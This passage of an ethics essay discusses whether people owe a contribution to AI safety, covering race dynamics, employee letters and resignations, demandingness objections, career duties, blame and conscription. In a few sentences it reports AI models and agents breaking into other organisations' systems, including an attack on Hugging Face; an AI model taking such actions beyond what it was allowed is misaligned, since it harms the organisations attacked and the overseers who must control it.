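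Some people inside AI companies have a better excuse, which is that a less careful rival will build superintelligence if they don't. Suppose the careless company's system would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful company's would have a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls to 15%. But racing may make both companies hurry. If that adds more than five percentage points to the risk from each, the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining. In general, joining reduces the risk only if

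chance of winning × difference in risk > risk added by racing

If the careful company is only two points safer and has a one in five chance of winning, joining does more harm than good once racing adds more than 0.4 points of risk. This calculation leaves out other benefits of joining, such as publishing safety research or persuading governments to regulate, and the chance that the company is wrong about how careful it is. If two companies each race because they think they are the safer one, at least one is mistaken. An engineer who works for the careless company can't use this excuse.

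The excuse also has to stay true. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. He left in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had given up, while nearly all of his colleagues stayed. An AI researcher who relies on a similar excuse should keep checking whether the rival she fears is close behind, and whether it would slow down if her company did.

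AI companies can slow down despite competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

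If rivals are the obstacle, a company owes some effort to reach an agreement with them. Askell and colleagues list five things that make such cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains, little to lose if the other side cheats, little to gain from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. Companies can change some of these, for instance by letting outsiders check what they are doing. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading companies to work together on pacing development. They thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

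Employees can help too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint letter about military uses of AI. The signatories believed the US government was using each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this would work only if neither knew the other's position. By signing together, they gave each company one less reason to assume the other would give in.

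### What insiders have done

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

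Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed the letter, based on the public list and LinkedIn staff numbers. The true shares may differ somewhat, but most employees clearly didn't sign. Some may have disagreed with the letter, and others may never have seen it. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and both companies endorsed the letter, so their employees were hardly defying management by signing. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories on the first day withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*.

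Nate Soares thought the statement too soft. He pointed out that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, we would close it at once, even if they said it could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz replied that a blunter statement would have attracted fewer signatures, which is probably true. But signing a request to somebody else is a very small response from someone who believes she is helping to build something that dangerous.

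Others have left. In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, and Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Sharma had found it hard to make sure the company's principles guided what it did.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September got far more attention. He had spent three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model gains most of its abilities. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as saying, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore." He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he asked other researchers whether they should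 keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* also reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he could keep any of his shares. He said he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would make it do so. His objection was therefore more to what Anthropic was trying to build than to how it had behaved so far.

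Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with part of this but stayed at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

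### Should a worried researcher stay?

People who stay at an AI company can build safety measures into its products, which outsiders can't. They can also object to a decision while objecting may still change it. And if everyone who worries about catastrophe leaves, the people left to decide when to launch will be less worried.

Insiders can also be more persuasive in public. Hubinger's warning was news partly because he works at Anthropic, and Coxon's partly because he had just resigned from it. Coxon can't draw attention that way again, but Hubinger can give another warning as an employee if the company lets him.

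The case against staying is that a worried researcher may help her company more than she helps the public. The company can use her work to build more powerful models and her reputation to reassure regulators. She may also have less influence than she thinks. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even safety researchers sometimes decide they should leave. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, resigned in September and called for an end to the "manic race" between companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*.

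Whether someone can justify working at an AI company depends a great deal on her job. If she works on pretraining and shares Hubinger's estimate, it's hard to see how she could justify her work by saying that it's interesting or that someone else would do it. She would need good reason to believe that her company is more careful than its competitors and that its joining the race lowers the risk, and she should be able to name something she has made safer by being there. Otherwise she should move to safety work or leave. A safety researcher has a much better case for staying, provided the company acts on her findings. If it uses her tests only to justify releases it has already planned, she could probably do more good at an independent institute.

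Money makes it harder for a researcher to judge fairly whether she should stay. Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion when Coxon left, so employees with shares had a strong financial incentive to believe that staying was right. That doesn't show they were wrong, but it is a good reason for a researcher to write down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company launching a model that failed its safety tests, and to give a copy to a friend who owns no shares.

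## How much can be asked, and can it include a career?

An engineer who has spent years making AI more dangerous has little basis for objecting that helping to make it safer would be inconvenient. Most people have a stronger objection because they did nothing to create the danger. Working on AI safety full-time could mean leaving the career they trained for, losing half their income and moving away from their friends. Someone might accept a duty to help and still think this is far too much to ask.

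### The demandingness objection

Philosophers make a similar complaint about utilitarianism, which requires us to do whatever produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Suppose an engineer could spend Saturday evening at a concert or testing AI models. If the testing would do strangers more good than the concert would do her, she has to do the testing, and the same comparison applies every Saturday after that. According to the demandingness objection, a theory that requires so much must be mistaken.

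Cullity's *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition* points out that the problem arises even without utilitarianism, from the ordinary idea that we should help people when an insignificant sacrifice would do them a lot of good. So many people are in need that we never run out of such chances, and the small sacrifices can add up to a very large one.

Bernard Williams, who invented George the chemist, thought utilitarianism had a more basic problem than the size of the sacrifices it demands. People build their lives around projects and attachments, such as raising a family or playing the cello. A utilitarian has to treat her own projects as just one source of wellbeing among many, and drop them whenever doing so would increase total wellbeing. Williams argued that this requirement attacks her integrity, by which he meant her wholeness as a person, not her honesty. A cellist who gave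 up music because a calculation favoured AI safety, and who would give up AI safety if next year's calculation favoured malaria, would barely have a life of her own.

Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, discusses a reply by Elizabeth Ashford. She blames the state of the world instead of the theory. Extreme poverty is a constant emergency, and emergencies disrupt people's projects on any sensible view. Mogensen answers with an economic model in which there is no poverty at all. Each generation is equally rich within itself and decides how much of its output to save for later ones. The share it should save to maximise total wellbeing is approximately

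(*r* − *δ*) ÷ (*η* × *r*)

where *r* is the return on savings, *δ* is the chance of extinction in each period, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a 4% return, a 0.1% chance of extinction and *η* set at 1, each generation should save 97.5% of everything it produces. Hardly anyone would accept that, and it can't be blamed on an emergency. Nor does it arise because other people shirk, so Murphy's fair-share limit doesn't help.

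Ashford's reply applies better to AI safety than to saving. If the danger is real, it is an emergency that may last only a few decades. A field of a few thousand people also can't make good use of 97.5% of anyone's output. But a few decades is long enough that someone who gave up the cello for that time would no longer be a cellist.

### Counting your own life for more

Samuel Scheffler's solution is to let each person give her own life extra weight. In Mogensen's version, she is required to do something only if it produces the highest value of

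her own wellbeing + (everyone else's wellbeing ÷ *k*)

where *k* is a number greater than 1. If *k* is 10, she has to make a sacrifice only when others would gain more than ten times what she loses.

Suppose that an engineer would lose a fifth of a lifetime's wellbeing by choosing a safety career over the one she prefers. On the invented figures used earlier for a researcher whose place someone else would probably fill, she might save 190 lives, 19 or 0.19, depending on how much the whole field reduces the risk. If she would save 190, she may refuse only if *k* is at least 950, and if she would save 19, only if *k* is at least 95. If she would save 0.19, she may refuse whatever *k* is, because she would lose more than others would gain, and even a strict utilitarian would tell her to refuse. So we can't say whether Scheffler's permission covers her without knowing how much the field reduces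 the risk, and nobody knows that.

Mogensen thinks the permission fails altogether once we count future people. If 10¹⁶ people could still live, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. If a person may value her own life at *k* times a stranger's, she could refuse to die for that reduction only if *k* were above 100 million. On larger estimates of the future population, *k* would have to be above 10²⁰. But then she wouldn't have to accept even a one in 12 billion risk of death, roughly the risk of driving 65 metres, to save all 8.2 billion people alive today. No single value of *k* allows her to refuse in the first kind of case without also allowing her to refuse in the second.

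This is a serious problem for a permission that works by multiplication, but less so for someone who thinks that others can't demand certain sacrifices, or that the lives of people who may never exist don't count in the same way.

### What refusing costs other people

David Sobel objects that the debate has focused only on the helper's sacrifice. Suppose a man has two healthy kidneys and a woman will die without one of them. A theory that lets him keep both is far more demanding for her than a theory that requires him to donate one is for him. Sobel concludes that people who complain only about the helper's sacrifice have already assumed that it matters more than the sacrifice of the person who goes without help.

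That is a good reply when the engineer's money would otherwise buy mosquito nets. It is weaker for AI safety, since her refusal only slightly increases the risk to each living person, whereas the woman who doesn't get a kidney dies. As Mogensen points out, it hardly works for future people, because anything that changes the long-term future also changes who is born. If people in 2300 live badly because we neglected the future, most of them wouldn't have existed had we done better, so we can't easily say that our neglect made them worse off (unless their lives are so bad that they aren't worth living). Meanwhile, a theory on which donors should concentrate on the far future is very demanding for people who are poor now.

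### Do higher stakes cancel permissions?

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that personal permissions give way when enough is at stake. Slightly simplified, their "stakes-sensitivity argument" runs:

1. When the stakes are very high, helping wouldn't involve seriously wronging anyone, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, a person ought to choose one of the best options.
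2. The most important decisions that people face today meet all of these conditions.
3. So in those decisions, people ought to choose one of the best options.

They hold separately that the best options are those that most improve the far future, and AI safety research is one of their main examples. They compare the present with wartime, when people may lose their usual permission to buy luxuries, live with their families or avoid serious danger. The first premise is close to Singer's weaker principle, and the online post *In defense of stakes sensitivity* calls it "extremely modest".

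Much depends on what "ought" means. The same post suggests that a reason can determine what a good person would do without creating a duty. If so, Greaves and MacAskill could be right that an engineer ought to join a safety institute, yet she might not deserve blame for declining.

The wartime comparison also leaves out how countries at war share the sacrifices. In 1940 Britons could see the bombs falling, and the government conscripted their neighbours along with them. Someone who changes career for AI safety does so based on a forecast, while their neighbours carry on as before. Even without conscription, some people would have had a duty to fight, but that duty would be harder to justify.

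Other critics reject the way the argument adds up benefits. If we follow Scanlon and compare people one at a time, nobody alive gains enough from a single engineer's work to demand it of her. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would mean no soldier, voter or protester has to act, since each also makes only a tiny difference to any other person, yet we think some of them do. They concede in a footnote that none of these people is leaving identified victims to die, as a donor who moves her money from malaria to AI may be.

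In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen questions the step from what would be best to what we ought to do, because our choices determine which future people exist. Greaves and MacAskill reply that climate policies also change who is born, and governments clearly ought to have them. Even if they are right, governments may have duties that their citizens don't share. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) argue that the standard case for giving great weight to the far future may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

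Careers enter the argument through the second premise. Greaves and MacAskill think that choosing a career for the sake of the long-term future may involve some sacrifice, but far less than people are clearly permitted to refuse. Their example is Adam, a young graduate who could train as either a development economist or an AI safety researcher. Adam has already decided to spend his working life helping people, so choosing AI safety may not require much sacrifice from him. The argument is much less convincing for someone who hasn't made that decision, such as a cellist.

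They also admit that their premises might seem to require people to give away most of what they have. They don't set a limit, but say that even if there is one, most people in rich countries are nowhere near it. That is probably true, but it supports changing career less well than it supports doing somewhat more.

### Are the stakes as high as they say?

David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, argues that the stakes are lower than they look, and that believing in a high risk of extinction makes them lower still. His simplest model assumes that each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we survive this century, we can expect to enjoy *v* ÷ *r* in total, counting this century itself. Someone who reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises our chance of surviving by *f* × *r*, so the benefit is

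*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A high risk gives us more to prevent now, but it also means that something else will probably drive us extinct soon afterwards.

Thorstad then supposes that later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people are alive or their lives are better. The table shows the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in units where the value of the present century is 1.

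| Risk per century | Every century equally good | Value rises in proportion to time | Value rises with the square of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

The benefit is enormous only in the bottom right-hand corner, where the risk is small, but people who campaign for AI safety usually believe the risk is large. Even if someone could cut a 20% risk by a tenth in every century at once, the benefit in the simple model would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

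A campaigner can avoid this result by arguing that we live in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth about 1,000 centuries of human life, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 20 centuries instead of 0.1. If the dangerous period lasts five centuries, the same cut is worth about 8.

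Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, contends that the arguments for expecting existential risk to fall are too weak if they don't appeal to AI. One argument that does is that superintelligence under human control might prevent later wars and pandemics. Anyone who expects this has a reason to think the danger will pass, but they would still have to explain why the risk would stay low for a thousand centuries.

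Thorstad's argument removes the astronomical numbers, but a tenth of a century of human life is still a huge amount of good for a society to pay for. It is less clear how much good one donor can buy. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. In proportion, $10,000 has a one in ten billion chance, which saves about 0.8 lives in expectation if we count only the 8.2 billion people alive now. Good estimates for mosquito nets are at least as favourable. So on these figures, if we leave out the far future, AI safety is one good cause among several, and the case for overriding people's ordinary permissions is no stronger than it is for malaria.

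### Why a career is different

Donating money leaves most of a person's life unchanged, but a career takes up many of her waking hours for decades and shapes what she knows, whom she meets and often whom she marries. Cholbi's *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs* therefore groups careers with marriage as "identity-based" choices, which are choices about what kind of person to become.

Cholbi gives the example of Truman, who likes Stella but doesn't love her. She adores him, and her family and their friends hope they will marry. Marrying her might well produce more happiness overall, but Truman has no duty to do it. Cholbi thinks we should be almost as free to choose a career, as long as it doesn't involve killing, cheating or otherwise harming people.

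The comparison is only partly convincing, because Truman would have to pretend to love Stella for the rest of his life, while plenty of people do useful work for years without loving it. Cholbi quotes Norman Care's remark that "one may be, in important part, one's career", but Care argued that in a world with so much deprivation, service to others should come before self-realisation when we choose a career.

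Cholbi is a little stricter about jobs, meaning particular posts within a career. Gina, a biochemist, can either do laboratory research that she would enjoy and that may lead to treatments for unpleasant but non-fatal diseases, or lobby officials to approve a drug that could save hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks she may choose the laboratory. If she had to take the lobbying job because it does more good, she would have to take the next such job too, and the one after that. And several of her classmates could do the lobbying just as well. She owes her fair share of the collective effort to improve the world, which the laboratory research provides. Someone whose job contributes nothing can do their share by volunteering or giving.

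Cholbi recognises that both of his reasons have limits. He allows that it might be reasonable to require Gina to lobby if she had to put her own interests aside only once, or if nobody else could do the job. He also says that fair shares aren't equal, and that people with comfortable lives and many options should do more. A senior researcher who can supervise beginners, and whose post would otherwise stay empty, is much closer than a new graduate to the case where nobody else could do the job.

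### Does justice require useful work?

One can also argue for a duty about careers from what people are entitled to, since someone has to produce it. Berkey (2026) surveys this debate in *Productive Justice*. G. A. Cohen imagines a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. If both jobs paid the same, she would rather garden, although she would enjoy medicine more than most people enjoy their jobs. She would become a doctor for more than double that salary. Paying her that much makes everyone better off but creates inequality. Forcing her to practise medicine at the equal salary avoids the inequality but takes away her freedom. Letting her garden leaves sick people worse off.

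Cohen thinks it would be wrong for her to refuse medicine at the equal salary, but also wrong for the state to force her to choose it. Paula Casal doubts that people are really free to choose their work in a society where everyone feels bound in this way. Cécile Fabre instead asks why the state shouldn't use force if the need is so great.

Joseph Carens suggests that people should take whatever work earns the highest market price, because the price reflects how much others value it. (In his scheme, taxes then equalise everyone's income.) Critics object that unpaid care work is valuable too. The rule has a similar problem with AI safety research, which is often a public good, so the people who benefit don't pay for it. A bank will usually offer a mathematician more than a safety institute can, and under Carens's rule the mathematician should then take the bank job.

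Lucas Stanczyk argues that the difficulty arises even if we don't care about equality. Most of us believe that people have a right to basic medical care, that nobody acts unjustly by choosing a lawful job, and that the state may not assign people to jobs except to protect basic liberties, as in military service. But suppose no doctor is willing to work in a poor region. If no doctor has to go and the state may not send one, it is hard to see how the patients are suffering an injustice.

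Stanczyk would let the state require newly trained doctors to serve in such places for a time, and restrict their emigration. Berkey replies that this may not produce enough doctors. If a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year and compulsory service deters 200 of them, it will fall short, and conscripting people into medical school might be the only way to guarantee the full number. He thinks it makes more sense to accept that individuals can have a duty to do needed work voluntarily.

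It isn't obvious that this applies to AI safety. People plausibly have a right to be protected from catastrophe, much as they do from invasion. But Berkey's argument is strong only when better pay can't attract enough people, and governments have hardly tried paying for safety research on a large scale. The shortage that money can't easily fix is of senior supervisors. Even in their case, the argument shows only that somebody ought to do the work. We can't say that a particular person ought to do it without knowing how burdensome it would be for her and what she has already contributed.

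### Does talent create duties?

Being good at a kind of work doesn't seem to be enough to oblige someone to do it. Gillian Brock and Michael Blake debate a related question in *Debating Brain Drain* (2015), a book about doctors and other skilled people who leave poor countries. Brock thinks that a poor country with a legitimate government may require them to serve for a short period before leaving, or tax them afterwards. Besides their talent, her case depends on their fellow citizens having helped pay for their training and badly needing their skills, and on the government having told them the terms before they began.

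Blake argues that a state may not force people to stay. Someone who leaves ends the relationship that gave the state its authority over her, and he doesn't think the state may use that authority to stop her. His objection is to coercion, so it leaves open whether a doctor who leaves has done something wrong.

The case for a duty is weaker for a machine learning graduate than for the doctor. Taxpayers may have paid part of her fees, but nobody told her that the degree would commit her to two years of safety research, and her country doesn't depend uniquely on her. Her talent does make her help more valuable, and anyone with a duty to help should consider their talents when deciding how. An excellent programmer who wants to help with AI safety, for example, would probably help more by programming than by doing clerical work.

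### If you help at all, must you help well?

That thought is close to what philosophers call a conditional obligation, a duty a person has only if she does, or doesn't do, something else. In the example of the two children in a burning building, you may stay outside, but if you go in, you have to bring out both.

Joe Horton noticed that these two judgements seem to have an absurd result. If you aren't going to save both children, you can either save one, which is wrong, or save neither, which is permissible, so it seems you ought to save neither. Muñoz and Pummer, in *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, treat the case as a counterexample to the rule behind this reasoning, that you have to take the only permissible option left.

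In *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing*, Pummer solves the problem by making permissions conditional too. Saving only one child is wrong, because you could have saved both. But if you aren't going to save both, you may save one.

Does this support the slogan "If you work in AI, work on safety"? It would if safety were like the second child, in other words if it did more good and required no further sacrifice. Consider an engineer whose company offers her a post on its search team or its safety team, with the same pay, hours and colleagues. If she finds both equally interesting and would be equally good at both, she has no excuse for preferring search. But people rarely face such a choice. Usually the safety job pays less or takes years of retraining, and a person who may refuse a sacrifice by staying out of AI may presumably refuse it after joining. Unlike the rescuer, who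 has already accepted the danger of the fire, she has accepted only a salary. (If her present work endangers people, she has a reason to change it that has nothing to do with conditional obligations.)

Pummer's solution is more useful as advice to campaigners. Suppose an engineer tests chatbots for dangerous medical advice, though she could do more good by studying how to keep control of superintelligence. If a campaigner convinces her that her present work is wrong, she might leave to work at a bank. If she isn't going to do the more important work, it is permissible for her to keep testing chatbots, and the campaigner would be foolish to talk her out of it.

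### Four people

The arguments give different answers for different people. The table compares their answers for a machine learning graduate with offers from a safety institute and a bank, a nurse with two children and a disabled father, a retired man who gives $10,000 a year to charity, and a doctor whose work does about as much good as safety research would.

| | Graduate | Nurse | Retired donor | Doctor |
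|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheffler's permission | Institute, if it would do enough good for what she gives up | Small favours at most | A gift, if it would do enough good for what he gives up | Stay |
| Stakes-sensitivity | Institute | Political support | Give to safety, and probably give more | Stay, unless future people count heavily |
| Cohen | Institute, even at lower pay | Keep nursing | No demand about work | Stay |
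| Carens | Bank, if it pays more | Whichever suitable job pays most | No demand about work | Whichever suitable job pays most |
| Cholbi | Either, with a fair share done somewhere | She has probably done her share | A fair share, if he hasn't done it | She has probably done her share |
| Conditional obligation | No demand, unless she would do AI work anyway | No demand | If he gives, give where it does more good | No demand |

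Suppose the institute offers the graduate $120,000 and the bank $250,000. Neither salary would make her poor, so the pay cut is a weak excuse by itself. It matters more whether she would like the work and whether the institute has someone equally good waiting. If she would enjoy both jobs and the institute has struggled to fill the post, she ought to take it, and her friends could fairly ask why if she didn't. If she would be miserable there, she may go to the bank and give some of the difference away. She doesn't have to choose a career for life at 23, since she could spend two years at the institute and still join a bank afterwards.

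Besides her own wellbeing, the nurse has to protect her children and her father, who have claims on her that strangers don't. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some permissions, such as saving your own child, may hold however high the stakes are. Her job is also already useful. If a candidate asks for her vote on AI testing, she could reasonably spend ten minutes thinking about the question. Asking her to give up her weekends would be unreasonable on every view in the table except a strict reading of the stakes-sensitivity argument.

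The donor can't object that safety research would take over his life, because nobody is asking him for anything but money. Greaves and MacAskill's argument applies to him most strongly if he has already set aside $10,000 and only has to choose a cause. But the best choice still depends on whether he counts people who may never be born, and on whether he agrees with Thorstad. If he counts only people alive today, he could reasonably buy bed nets. If he wants the money to go to the hospice that looked after his wife, Williams would say he shouldn't have to justify that kind of attachment with a calculation.

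If we count only the good done for people alive now, the doctor seems to gain nothing for the world by retraining, because she already does comparable good. On Mogensen's reading of utilitarianism, however, any duty to her patients gives way to the chance of improving the next billion years, so she should start learning to program. Stanczyk's argument supports staying. If she is the only doctor in a poor district, her patients have a right to care that nobody else is there to provide, and leaving them for an AI safety institute could itself be unjust.

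## When may others press a person to contribute?

Whether a person ought to contribute is a separate question from who may pressure her to do so, and how. Suppose the graduate ought to take the job at the safety institute, because she would enjoy it and nobody equally good has applied, but she joins the bank instead. It doesn't follow that anyone may make her suffer for it. Similarly, a man who breaks a promise to have lunch with his sister does wrong, but his neighbours may not picket his house.

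### From giving reasons to using force

People who want the graduate to change her mind could try any of these, from the gentlest to the harshest:

| Form of pressure | Example | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | A friend sends her the evidence on AI risk | Honesty |
| Moral criticism | The friend tells her that refusing was wrong | A duty she has failed in, good evidence that she has no excuse, and a critic entitled to complain |
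| Public shaming | A campaigner posts her name and photograph | All of that, and a wrong serious enough to concern the public |
| Loss of standing | Researchers stop inviting her to conferences | All of that, and a connection between what she did and what she loses |
| Threats | A donor says he will withdraw her laboratory's grant | All of that, and a right to do the threatened thing for that reason |
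| Legal compulsion | The government fines her or assigns her to the institute | A law that treats similar people alike, a chance to appeal, and no gentler way to get the work done |

Only the altruistic request in the first row doesn't depend on a duty, so anyone may make it. Even giving reasons can become pressure when the speaker has power over the listener. Schaefer and colleagues want doctors to encourage patients to join medical trials, but they warn that a patient may fear her doctor will abandon her if she refuses. A professor who recommends safety research to a student should be equally careful if he will be writing her references.

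Threats are easy to confuse with conditional offers. A foundation that pays only for safety research isn't threatening a cancer researcher when it turns her down, because she had no claim to its money. If it had promised her a grant and then cancelled it to make her change fields, it would be taking away something she was entitled to.

### Who may blame her?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame explains why not everyone is free to blame a person who deserves it. Blame has to be proportionate. You may be annoyed with a friend who forgets your birthday, but you shouldn't vow never to speak to her again. If she already reproaches herself and is trying to do better, there may be no reason to blame her further. Critics also need evidence. It doesn't have to be proof beyond reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, but it is a fault to get angry before knowing the facts.

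It is particularly hard to tell whether someone has failed a duty to contribute to AI safety. If the duty is imperfect, one refusal shows very little, because the person may have helped last year or may give to a malaria charity. She may also have a private excuse, such as depression or a parent with dementia. Suppose 100 engineers turn down a request to test models, and only 20 of them have no good excuse. A campaigner who judges each case correctly four times in five will accuse 16 of those 20, but also 16 of the 80 who have a good excuse, so half the people she accuses will be innocent.

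Then there is the critic's own position. Philosophers say that someone lacks "standing" to blame if facts about him make his blame inappropriate, even when the other person did wrong. Patrick Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* lists four conditions that others have proposed:

- The critic isn't a hypocrite.
- He wasn't involved in the wrong himself.
- He has good grounds for thinking the person is blameworthy.
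- The matter is his business.

A banker who has never helped with AI safety would be a hypocrite if he blamed the graduate for joining his bank. A fellowship programme that rejected her could hardly blame her for not doing the work it stopped her from doing. Whether her choice is anyone else's business depends on why she has a duty to contribute. How she spends her working life is mostly her own affair. But if she relies on other people's tests and never checks any, her choice also concerns those testers, and if she builds something dangerous, it concerns everyone she endangers.

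Todd thinks that failing some of these conditions rules out only voicing blame, while failing others rules out even feeling it. If your friend's partner keeps interrupting him, it may not be your place to say anything, but you can still silently disapprove. If you also interrupt your own partner, Todd thinks you aren't entitled even to silent indignation. He argues that hypocrisy and involvement both matter because they show that the critic isn't committed to the values he is appealing to. Jacob Coxon, for example, spent three years on pretraining before he resigned from Anthropic. On Todd's account, if resigning showed that he now takes the danger seriously, his past work needn't stop him from criticising former colleagues.

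Some philosophers doubt that standing should matter much. Macalester Bell questions whether it is wise to dismiss hypocrites, who may be right. "Who are you to blame me?" can be a way to avoid the subject, and an engineer who says it to a critic who owns shares in AI companies still hasn't explained why her own work is safe. Yaure, in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter*, sees more use in such challenges, because they can start a conversation that brings the two people closer to a shared understanding of the supposed wrong. The engineer and her critic might discover that their real disagreement is about whether her company makes AI more dangerous.

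The encyclopedia also allows that critics may perhaps set these conditions aside if the stakes are high enough and blame would do enough good. Campaigners who expect human extinction will be tempted to use this exception, and would feel just as justified if they were wrong about the stakes. The exception also requires blame to do good, and shaming a nurse who has never tested a model would not save anyone.

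Proportion is especially hard to judge in public shaming, because no one person controls the amount. Ten thousand strangers might each send the graduate one mildly unkind message. None of them has done much harm, but she receives all ten thousand, much as each of Parfit's victims feels the combined effect of a thousand buttons. Anyone who posts her name should consider what the whole crowd is likely to do, as well as what he says himself.

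### Why not make people do it?

The debate over medical research is a useful guide because some people who think there is a duty to take part in research still don't want to enforce it. Schaefer and colleagues point out that many people believe in a duty to vote without wanting to punish those who don't, and that no country enforces promises between friends. They also think a person should generally decide what happens to her own body, even if she decides wrongly. The state may override that right in unusual circumstances, such as by requiring vaccination, but they don't think the present need for research is urgent enough to justify overriding it.

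They add that a creditor may not simply take what he is owed. Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, so she ought to lend him hers when he asks, but he may not take them from her shed without her consent. For the same reason, they would let a volunteer leave a trial without penalty, even when leaving is wrong.

Harris (2005), in *Scientific research is a moral duty*, is less firmly opposed to compulsion. He thinks the unfairness of free riding is "probably enough to justify an enforceable obligation", though force needn't be the first thing we try. He compares research with jury service in Britain, where at the time anyone aged 18 to 70 could be called for ten days or more and fined for not turning up. *Privacy revisited?* describes several utilitarians who have argued for a moral or even legal duty to take part in research, and puts Harris at the milder end.

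AI safety research doesn't require anyone to give blood, so the right over one's body doesn't protect engineers from a law that assigns them to test models. Jury service seems a closer comparison than forced blood donation. A government could call up programmers for two weeks each, pay them something, and excuse anyone with a sick child.

One reason to compel jurors is that a jury of paid volunteers would not be a fair sample of the community. A paid tester, however, is at least as good as a conscripted one, and probably better. A conscript who resents the work can run only the easy tests and report that she found nothing, and her report might reassure a company that ought to be worried. Research taste would be even harder to conscript, because an official can't order someone to have a good idea.

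### Taxing everyone or conscripting a few

Conscription also puts most of the burden on a small number of people. The graduate would give up $130,000 a year by working at the institute instead of the bank. If the government conscripted 1,000 people like her at the institute's salary, each would lose that amount. If it instead matched the bank's pay and hired 1,000 people who chose to come, the extra pay would cost $130 million a year, or about 40 cents for each of 330 million Americans.

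Nozick thought that taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour, since it makes them work part of the week for someone else's purposes. If so, conscription and taxation would differ only in degree. But the degree matters a great deal, because a taxpayer can still choose her occupation, work fewer hours and ignore AI altogether, while a conscript has to give up her own work to do someone else's.

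A defender of conscription could answer that money doesn't buy everything, as Chan and Harris say of medical research. Higher salaries won't create more senior supervisors overnight, but neither will conscription. Conscription could move some from other jobs, but so could better pay, a year's leave from a university or a faster visa, and governments should try those first.

Small and precise legal duties are easier to defend. Courts already compel witnesses to testify, because only they saw what happened. If an engineer knows that a model can help people make a nerve agent, the law could require her to tell a regulator. Reporting it would take her an afternoon, she may be the only person who has the information, and a court could check whether she had done it. If the law instead required her to "contribute to AI safety", a judge would have no way to decide whether she had obeyed.

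### Is goodwill enough?

Companies are a better target for compulsion than graduates. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. In response, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* that good intentions won't be enough. Everyone would gain if companies developed AI carefully and openly, but a company that pauses lets its rivals get ahead and still share in whatever safety its caution produces.

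Juvshik compares this to a city subway, where few people would buy a ticket if nobody checked. He says that when trust and goodwill can't stop free riding, regulation is often the only alternative, and it must include penalties. For AI, these could include large fines, the power to shut down experiments and, in extreme cases, criminal charges. He also suggests protecting whistleblowers.

The subway is an awkward example of a public good, because ticket barriers can keep out people who don't pay. A company can likewise refuse to sell its chatbot to someone. But it can't protect only its own customers from an AI catastrophe, so Juvshik's argument works best when the public good is safety rather than AI itself.

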